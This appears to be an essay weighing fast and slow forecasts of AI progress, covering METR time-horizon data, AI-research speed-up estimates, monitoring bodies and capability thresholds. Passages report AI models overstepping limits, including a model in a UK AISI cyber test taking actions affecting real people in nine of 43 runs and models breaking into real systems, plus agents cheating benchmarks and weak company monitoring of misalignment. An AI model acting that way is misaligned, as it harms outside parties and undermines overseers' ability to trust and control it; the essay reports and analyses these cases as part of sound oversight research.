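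If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, who finished them faster than the others would have, that could bias the growth rate as well. The problem Nguyen and Fithian found also remains, since a tenfold increase in task length is much easier in some parts of the scale than in others.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the expert panel that forecast AGI in the spring of 2026 to predict the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among the experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

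The experts had in effect extended the older trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, the rate METR had reported for the years since 2019, but recent progress had been faster. The experts also lacked information that Anthropic had. By the AI Futures Project's account, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February. Forecasting December therefore depended largely on knowing what Anthropic had already built.

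A longer time horizon should change people's minds less than the attention it gets would suggest. The fast view requires rapid growth, but the slow view is compatible with it, and both camps agreed in 2025 that AI might soon beat experts on most benchmarks. This is like the third row of the table, in which continued growth raises the reader's confidence from 30% to 36% and a lasting slowdown lowers it to 13%. The time horizon would be most informative if it stopped growing, unless it stopped only because METR had run out of hard tasks.

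METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), performance on tasks with checkable answers is still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

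These weaknesses are more informative than another point on the time horizon plot. Kapoor said they didn't surprise him, which fits his prediction of a lasting gap between checkable and open-ended work. Most of the fast forecasters expect AI to replace the best researchers in 2027, which would require the gap to close soon. However, the results depend on human judges, who can disagree or be prejudiced against work by a machine. A fair test would hide from the judges whether a person or a machine had produced each design.

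### How well do AI systems do in real work?

METR's own studies found that agents did worse when tasks were messier and when people judged the whole result, so records of real work inside AI companies are a useful check.

Without help, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Their success varies widely by type of task. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference (running a finished model).

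In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam used company data of this kind to argue that the best-known charts mislead people about AI's abilities. He compared the 80% horizon in real work at OpenAI and Google with the horizon METR would be expected to find for the same models. He had to estimate the second figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real horizon and 41 times Google's. By his figures, OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes.

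This is the best evidence for the slow view among the current measures, but the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work improved as fast as the benchmark, it would lag by 20 months with a doubling time of four months, or by about three years with a doubling time of seven months. The fast forecasters' dates would then be too early, but their forecasts would not be fundamentally wrong. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would imply. Four months is too short a period to be confident that this will continue, but if it does, the lag will keep growing and the benchmark will become an increasingly poor guide to real work.

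Naam considers the objection that some real tasks are impossible, for example because information is missing. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. OpenAI's figures somewhat fit this objection. Agents finish nearly half of tasks that take about three hours but fail at one in five of those that take 12 minutes, so something other than length seems to cause many of the failures. The company could test this by having people attempt a sample of the failed tasks. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, but checking this would require comparable data from Anthropic.

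Anthropic's published evidence looks more favourable to the fast view. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of Anthropic staff's most open-ended programming sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded. Anthropic also asked models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic concedes that this is an unfair comparison between people and AI, because it chose moments when people had gone wrong. But it used the same moments for every model, so the results are still some evidence that the models' judgement is improving.

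Measures also become less reliable when companies try to improve their results on them. Reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success, works best on tasks that a computer can score, so it improves performance on the kind of task that benchmarks contain. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which stops companies from training on those tasks but not on similar ones. It also checks for agents that cheated to get a good score. Counting lines of code has the same problem. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An AI can write a hundred lines where ten would do, with no extra effort from the engineer.

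### Do revenue and adoption favour either view?

Benchmark scores can improve without anyone finding the product more useful, but customers tend to stop paying for products that don't work. The AI Futures Project therefore uses the revenue of the leading AI company as an indicator. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, which now rises by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year.

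They give revenue less weight than programmers' speed-up, because revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company sets aside for customers. Also, no one knows how much revenue a company would have when AI could replace its programmers. The fast forecasters have to guess that figure, and their forecast date depends on it.

Rapid revenue growth fits the fast view somewhat better than the slow one. If most of the money came from programmers, it would show that AI was spreading where people can easily check its work, which Narayanan also expects. Revenue should distinguish the views better in a few years. If sales grew tenfold each year, a company with sales of $10 billion would match the size of today's world economy in about four years. Growth must slow sharply before then unless AI makes the economy enormously larger. On the slow view, revenue will level off at the size of an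 ordinary large industry, at least for a decade or two.

Adoption tests the slow forecast better than the fast one. A rapid rise in the share of working hours in which people use AI would count heavily against the slow forecast. If that share reached 50% by 2028, for example, organisations would have changed much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think possible. But the fast forecast doesn't depend on ordinary workplaces, so slow adoption there would hardly count against it. The number of people who have ever used a chatbot is even less informative, because both camps expected it to be large.

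### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Both camps accept that recursive self-improvement would support the fast forecast, so a speed-up in AI research is the closest thing they have to a shared indicator. It is also the hardest indicator for outsiders to measure, because AI companies hold nearly all the evidence.

METR, which had staff working at Anthropic from August to October 2026, estimated that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled. This estimate led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts, but it rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), other ways of analysing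 the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and the result fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its competitors might tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If the second explanation is right, a comparison between companies partly measures how much each one tunes its models to benchmarks.

A factor of 1.1 would fit the slow view, but 2.9 would be a serious problem for it. Readers can't narrow the range because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore know what METR concluded, but they can't apply Bayes'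 rule without knowing how likely the evidence would be if the slow view were right.

Even Anthropic's statements varied. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version of that report gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless when the uncertainty is so large, but it matters to Anthropic whether the estimate falls above or below two because the company has tied a safety commitment to that number.

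A doubling of overall progress would mean that researchers themselves were working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important, so that

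rate of new methods = √(labour × experiment computing)

With the same computing power, making 2.5 times as many improvements then takes about six times (2.5²) as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates that a speed-up of around ten times may be needed by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

The agreement between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks. Staff may well overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cotra's figure depends heavily on the assumption that labour accounts for half the result. If labour accounted for 70%, 2.5 times as many improvements would need less than four times the labour, but at 30% they would need 21 times. She calls the estimate very uncertain. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by measuring how much progress falls when a team has fewer chips.

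Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, takes METR's report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). A doubling without extra computing power rules out the view that a shortage of chips for experiments prevents any large speed-up. The shortage could still become serious a little later, which he considers the most plausible version of the argument. To test that version, evaluators would have to keep measuring the speed-up. If it rose from 2 to 3 and then to 5 while computing power grew at its usual rate, the shortage would not be holding research back. If it stayed near 2 while the models kept improving, the slow camp's bottlenecks would be the likely explanation.

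OpenAI publishes more data than Anthropic, but mostly about things that are easier to count. Its November report covers how much its researchers use agents, how they spend their time, how much code they change and how many experiments they run, as well as the company's score on the ECI. According to Udinmwen, some of its researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. The National Research Council recommended using substitute measures like these when direct data are unavailable, and these figures show that the company considers the agents worth the money. But the figures can grow very quickly without research progress growing as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two months before the November report, says that overall progress probably won't keep up with them, because research has many other bottlenecks.

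Even with better data, readers can't judge how strongly a result favors one forecast without knowing how likely each camp thought it was. The fast forecasters publish probabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe their expectations in words. Suppose the fast forecasters give a 70% chance that independent evaluators will find a threefold speed-up by the end of 2027, and the evaluators do find one. If the result was 10% likely on the slow view, a reader who started out 30% confident in the fast view should now be 75% confident in it. If it was 40% likely, the reader should be only 43% confident. Both camps would need to write down their probabilities before the result is known, since afterwards either side could easily say it had expected the result all along.

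## Who could monitor technology and be believed?

Readers can only use an indicator if they trust whoever measured it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled shows how hard it is to establish that trust, because the people who had seen enough to judge could not show anyone else their evidence. An evaluator that had not agreed to let Anthropic remove confidential material would have had much less information, though it could have published all of it.

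Some proposals for monitoring technology would give inspectors a legal right to enter laboratories, while others would rely on public information and a reputation for fairness. In a dispute between futurists and specialists, the monitor also has to convince both groups, even though they expect it to find different things.

### Should inspectors have legal powers?

Bill Joy wanted to give up the most dangerous research. Hughes thought states would never agree to that and proposed inspection instead. International agencies would watch laboratories and check that countries obeyed the rules, and could call for anything from economic sanctions to military force. His model was the IAEA, which investigates whether states are using nuclear power as a cover for weapons programmes.

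Hughes acknowledged that international arms monitoring had worked badly. Neither the United States nor Russia would accept inspections "anytime, anywhere" under their nuclear treaties of the early 1990s. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the Bush administration abandoned the talks in 2001 to protect companies' trade secrets and its own biodefence research. Hughes expected emerging technologies to need even more intrusive monitoring, because dangerous biological or nanotechnological work can be done in a small building. He thought AI research needed no particular building, so inspectors would have to monitor the world's computer networks. He admitted that the agencies he proposed might sound as quixotic as Joy's ban.

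The obstacle he described for AI has since become smaller. Companies train the most capable systems in very large data centres, which are easier to find than a bioweapons laboratory. But inspecting a data centre doesn't reveal what the model inside can do. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and physicists broadly agree on how much of it a bomb needs. Forecasters who expect fast progress in AI and those who expect slow progress have no comparable quantity, so even a perfect inspection could leave both sides as confident as before.

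The IAEA also has a conflict of interest, because it both promotes and inspects nuclear power. Its inflated 1974 forecast is a good reason to separate the people who measure a technology from the people whose job is to promote it, though it is not evidence against the IAEA's inspectors.

### Could a committee earn trust without powers?

Wallach, the "friendly skeptic" about accelerating technology, thought a body with no legal powers could do much of the work of overseeing it. In 2015 he and the law professor Gary Marchant proposed "governance coordination committees", one for each emerging technology, in *Coordinating Technology Governance*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A committee would gather existing research, point out gaps in regulation and bring together companies, agencies and campaigners, sometimes from hundreds of organisations. It would look first for soft measures,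 such as industry standards and codes of conduct, and recommend laws only where these were impossible or insufficient. The committee could also put pressure on an industry by warning that it would otherwise propose a more bureaucratic law.

The committee would also report when a technology was about to cross a critical threshold, and would distinguish imminent harms from those that depended on future discoveries. In effect, it would regularly give an opinion on the dispute between futurists and specialists.

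Marchant and Wallach pointed to several bodies that had done part of this job:

- The International Council on Nanotechnology ran public forums and a database of safety studies. It lived mainly on membership fees of $50,000 a year from companies, which made some campaign groups reluctant to take part, and it had closed by the time they wrote.
- The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies published influential reports and a public database from 2005 to 2011.
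- National Research Council committees bring together 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake in the question. They usually meet for a year or two, partly in private, and have to reach a consensus.

A coordination committee would have the advantage of meeting in the open and not needing a consensus. Because it could publish disagreements, it could have printed both the cautious estimates of ice flow and the rough ones that the IPCC left out in 2007.

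Nobody would have to listen to a new committee, and Marchant and Wallach conceded that it would need both credibility and influence, each of which depends on the other. They hoped that respected retired leaders from industry, government or universities would found one. They suggested funding it through Congress, a foundation or a mixture of sources, as with the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund together. Industry money alone would look like a conflict of interest. They expected some readers to find the whole plan "hopelessly naive", and replied that institutions can manage complicated solutions once people recognise the need, although that recognition often takes a tragedy. They wanted a trial in a field where opinions had not yet hardened, unlike genetically modified food, and AI was one of their two candidates.

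Three years later, *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (Wallach and Marchant, 2018) proposed a global committee for AI and robotics with national and regional partners. It also explained how other institutions could enforce soft measures. The US Federal Trade Commission already treats a company that breaks its public promises as having deceived its customers. Insurers can require a company to follow a code of conduct before they cover it, as they increasingly did with nanotechnology. Journals can reject papers that don't meet a standard, and governments can refuse to buy products that don't meet one.

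They wanted to begin with a global congress, and supporters organised one for Prague in April 2020. The pandemic forced them to cancel it six weeks beforehand, and they held smaller online events in 2021 instead. ICGAI, the congress's own organisation, describes its main result as a proposal for another body, a Global Governance Network for AI. Other international initiatives had started by then. Even without the pandemic, the committee would have struggled to monitor AI, because it would have known only what companies chose to tell it. This was less of a problem for nanotechnology, where scientists published much of the important work in journals.

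### Why did Congress close its technology office?

The United States once had a permanent office for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 to give it early indications of the good and bad effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. The office produced more than 750 reports, which generally set out the options and left the choice to Congress. Some of its findings were unwelcome. In 1984, for example, it published a paper expressing strong doubt that weapons in space could protect the population from a nuclear attack, as President Reagan's missile defence programme aimed to do.

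In 1995 a new Republican majority, led in the House by Newt Gingrich, ended the office's funding of roughly $20 million a year. Critics had called it slow and said that other agencies could do the same work. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. Since 2019 a team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has done similar assessments on a smaller scale. The office's evenly divided board had helped it look fair to both parties, but could not prevent a single budget decision from closing it.

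In 2022, a law professor who studies the biosciences proposed two new kinds of organization with this danger in mind. The first, a Horizon Scanning Group, would have at least ten full-time professionals, guaranteed funding for its first ten years and contracts that protected staff from dismissal without good cause. Each year it would publish a short list of perhaps five technologies that deserved attention, with estimates of how plausible each was and when it might arrive. He estimated that it would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. He thought a group of national science academies might be a better parent organization than a government, because a new government could abolish it.

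His example of successful scanning is a January 2015 workshop in Napa, California, on editing human genes. Twelve scientists and two law professors agreed there that nobody should yet make genetic changes that children would inherit. They published this view in *Science* that March, and national academies took up the question. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead anyway and announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. The author still counts the workshop as a partial success, because years of discussion had prepared scientists to condemn the experiment almost unanimously. He argues that plenty of governments and companies scan the horizon but hardly anyone hears about the results, and that the Napa group drew more attention because two of its members had Nobel Prizes.

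The second kind of body, a Technology Audit Group, would follow one technology after people had begun to use it. Each group would report regularly on how its technology was changing, where people were using it, what good and harm it had done, and what to do next. He suggested AI as one of the first five subjects.

The division between scanning and auditing fits the dispute over AI. A scanning group would deal mainly with capabilities, where the fast forecasters have made their boldest predictions. An audit group would measure diffusion and effects, the main subjects of Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts. A government that pays only for scanning will collect a lot of evidence about the fast forecasters' predictions and very little about Narayanan and Kapoor's.

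### Can governments measure AI themselves?

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should do much of the measuring themselves instead of calling in experts whenever something surprised them. Whittlestone had worked on the "canaries" method of finding early warnings, and Clark had just co-founded Anthropic. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes.

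Whittlestone and Clark gave facial recognition as an example. In 2018 researchers showed that several companies' systems worked less well for some skin types and genders, and IBM improved its system in response. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant differences between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run tests like these continuously, and to track research papers, benchmark scores, spending, adoption and cases of harm. If governments did the work in-house, they would gain staff who understood the technology and could question what companies told them.

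The 2021 plan deliberately limited governments to examining what was commercially available and asking for no more information than an ordinary customer could get. This made the plan cheap and hard for companies to oppose. But Anthropic had not released Model 2, the most capable model covered by its *Risk Report* (2026). A government following the plan could not have tested Model 2 or learned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The plan would still work well for tracking adoption, which customers and employers can observe.

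Whittlestone and Clark predicted that without such a programme, companies would increasingly know things that governments did not. This has happened, and *The Closing Window* (2026) argues for a stronger remedy. Companies would have to report their models' capabilities, any incidents and their hardware stocks to the government, and the law would protect employees who spoke out. The proposal gives particular attention to progress in automating AI research, which both camps agree would favour the fast forecast.

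Telling a government is different from telling the public, however. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes a presidential order from that June calling for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There may be good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as those on a model's ability to attack computer systems. But if outsiders don't know what officials test or how, they can't distinguish a careful examination from a superficial one, and neither camp has reason to change its forecast because of the tests.

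### What can the existing AI bodies see?

Four bodies already do part of this work for AI.

| Body | Can it see unreleased systems? | Can it publish freely? | Does it include both camps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No | Yes | Yes, among its advisers |
| UN scientific panel on AI | No | Yes, but it may not prescribe policy | Its rules balance countries, not forecasts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, if companies agree | Mostly, but it withholds sensitive results | Not by design |
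| METR | Yes, if companies agree | Companies can remove confidential material | Not by design |

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to a climate assessment. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and about a hundred experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the text. The senior advisers included Acemoglu and Narayanan as well as Hinton, so people with very different expectations could object. The report treated both slow and extremely rapid progress as possible.

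Its weakness is that it summarises published research. The writers finished in early December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI announced a new reasoning model with much better results than earlier ones. Bengio had to add a note about them at the front. The organisers have since published shorter updates between editions, which reduce the delay, but the writers still can't see what companies keep private.

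The UN General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's 40 members come from around the world, serve as individuals and summarise existing research. The panel can therefore speak to many countries that have no AI industry and might distrust a report from London or California. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026, which will make the panel's findings easier to ignore in the country where most leading AI companies are based.

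The panel's work feeds into a yearly UN meeting on AI governance. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries. Recurring themes included the gap between rich and poor countries, human rights and the protection of children. These issues need attention whichever forecast is right, but a meeting that large is unlikely to determine which one is.

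The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, can test systems itself. It has no general legal right to demand access, so it depends on agreements with companies, but it can get more access than an ordinary customer can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

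The institute published this itself in August 2026, although it was embarrassing for both sides, because the model had misbehaved and the institute had deliberately left it connected to the internet. That was the institute's normal practice at the time, but it no longer is. When a body has reported its own part in an accident, it is easier to believe when it reports on other occasions that nothing went wrong.

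### What did METR's reviews of Anthropic reveal?

METR reviewed Anthropic's assessments of its own risks several times in 2026, with different access each time. In May, METR (2026) examined the company's argument, based partly on a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR objected that the survey's sample was too small and its questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. With only Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed.

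In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined a different danger, that a model might cause great harm by acting against its developers' intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from the internal version of the August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions.

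Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk had been low in July, as Anthropic claimed. However, they attributed this mostly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

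This is more serious than missing detail. If a company removed material at random, a careful reader of the public version would be less certain than the reviewers but would have no reason to think the missing material was worse. Here the missing examples were unfavorable, so the public version made the monitoring look better than it was. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each omission, but the effect on the reader would be the same.

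METR had much more access for the study of research speed that it published in November. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence this time, but METR had secured the right to disclose that material was missing and whether its conclusions depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

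The reviewers who had the least access published everything they wrote, while those who had the most had to leave out their best material. This is probably because a reviewer with little access has few secrets to give away. A lack of redactions is therefore a poor sign of how much a review can tell its readers.

Outside access can help even before a reviewer reads anything, because employees preparing the files may notice what an internal search missed. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as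 serious.

### Is METR independent enough?

In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR cannot credibly monitor Anthropic because it has too few people and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that under the standards of financial auditing, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest.

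The social ties are a fair concern, but METR's record suggests they haven't made it timid. It twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risks were low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already passed the company's own early warning threshold. The point about authority is much harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings, because they work for the state. METR, by contrast, could lose its access. It may never soften a finding for that reason, but readers can't check. A law that guaranteed access would remove the doubt, whoever the evaluators were.

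Some people close to METR doubt that "auditing" is the right word. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs standardised claims to check and settled methods for checking them. Accountants have both, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. An evaluator's verdict is therefore mostly a judgement, and Cotra argues that the evidence behind it should be public so that researchers can develop proper standards.

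People who fear rapid progress should take Anthropic's reason for withholding evidence seriously, because publishing everything might help its competitors and speed up that progress. But the reason applies more strongly to a description of a new training method, which could help a competitor, than to an example of weak monitoring, which would be of little use to one.

### How could a monitor convince both camps?

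When evidence has to stay secret, reviewers could still report how much it changed their estimates. Suppose a reviewer thinks a risk is 2% after reading the public version of a report and 5% after reading the full one. The odds have risen from 2/98 to 5/95, a factor of about 2.6. Readers who trust the reviewer's reading of the evidence can multiply their own odds by the same factor. Someone who started at 1% would go to about 2.5%, and someone who started at 20% would go to about 39%. They would still disagree, but both would have learned from material that neither had seen. Jurkovic and colleagues gave the direction of the change, which was useful, but a number would have been more useful.

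This works only if the two camps would interpret the evidence the same way, but METR reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to interpret much of what Anthropic had removed. When evidence is that ambiguous, the choice of reviewer matters almost as much as having one. None of the arrangements with AI companies described here reserves a place for a reviewer from each camp.

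A company could show the same confidential evidence to one forecaster who expects fast progress and one who expects slow progress, and let each publish their estimates from before and after seeing it. If both estimates shifted towards faster progress, outsiders would have strong evidence for it without seeing the confidential material. If the estimates moved further apart, outsiders would know that the confidential evidence doesn't settle the question, and could stop assuming that people inside the companies already know the answer. Both reviewers would have to sign confidentiality agreements, and either might be tempted to defend a position they had already taken in public. But letting two more people read the evidence would add very little to the risk that it reaches a competitor.

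## How can anyone tell that a threshold has been crossed?

Even a reviewer whom both camps trust has to know what to look for, and many proposals use a threshold for this. A threshold is a level of a technology, defined in advance, beyond which people expect its risks or effects to differ in kind. It becomes a trigger when they also agree in advance on what to do once the technology reaches that level. Neither needs a date, so a forecaster who expects the level in 2027 and one who expects it in 2060 can accept the same rule.

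Thresholds can apply to inputs, such as the computing power used to train an AI system; to capabilities, meaning what the system can do in tests; or to effects, such as deaths or faster economic growth.

| Threshold on | Example | When people can know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An input | Training takes more than 10^25 operations | Before training ends | Poor guide to what the system can do |
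| A capability | The system can do the work of a company's whole research staff | After tests, usually before release | Only as good as the tests |
| An effect | AI causes a deadly accident | After the event | Too late to prevent it |

Inputs are easy to measure because companies plan their use of computing power before training starts. Effects are the hardest evidence to dispute, and governments have often waited for them, but waiting means accepting the harm. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argue that lasting international rules rarely come from foresight alone. The Chernobyl accident led to nuclear safety norms and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new rules for banks, though experts had long understood both risks.

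### What does the EU's computing threshold catch?

The European Union has put an input threshold into law. Under the text as of July 2026, given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model counts as a "systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Benchmarks and other tests can also establish high impact capabilities, and the European Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

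The number dates from 2023 and is now outdated. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The law requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one, and the July text still set the threshold at 10^25.

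Suppose better methods make training three times as efficient every year. After three years, a company would need only a twenty-seventh of the computing power, or about 4 × 10^23 operations, to match a model that needed 10^25 in 2023. It could then build the kind of model the law was originally meant to catch while staying far below the threshold. Many models above the threshold, meanwhile, would be well behind the leading ones. The threshold is still an easy way to choose which models to test first, and regulators can correct it through the law's other routes.

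### What are Anthropic's capability thresholds?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary and mostly concerns capabilities. The version that took effect on 8 July, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, has four thresholds:

- AI that significantly helps people with basic scientific training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
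- AI that can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- AI that people rely on heavily and give access to sensitive systems, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.
- AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself.

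The third threshold depends partly on how a model is used, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model more access.

For now, Anthropic assesses the last threshold only for AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress as a whole has doubled in speed. The new pace must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

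Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18.

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to check the logs for security threats, pursue ambitious security research, and submit its findings to outside review. It recommends much stricter measures for the whole industry but won't commit to following them alone, because less careful companies might then take the lead. It promises to delay development until it can make a strong case for safety, but only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

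### Did Anthropic cross its research threshold in 2026?

Between August and November, this one threshold received several different answers.

| Date | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | AI was speeding up progress by less than a factor of two |
| 5 November | METR | Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 6 November | Cotra | Anthropic seems to have crossed it already |
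| 9 November | Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is "uncertain" |
| 10 November | Anthropic's stock-market filing | The company has met it |

Some of these answers are compatible. METR called an earlier crossing plausible, but most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not happened by July. Cotra gave a personal reading and had not seen the confidential evidence. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic's last two statements can both be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

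In the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it had based this decision on its expectations for future models and its overall pace, not on its observations of current models. The policy allows this because it counts a doubling that the company will "observe or expect". This approach is sound because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is done. On 2 November, Anthropic had added to an earlier version of the filing that it had in the past failed to notice such accelerations until after they happened.

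A threshold was supposed to let people who disagree about the future agree on an observation. If a company can count it as crossed based on what the company expects, they have to judge a forecast again. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. The company also stopped METR from publishing forecasts for future models that METR had seen. A sceptic's only reason to accept this forecast over any other is that it comes from people with better information.

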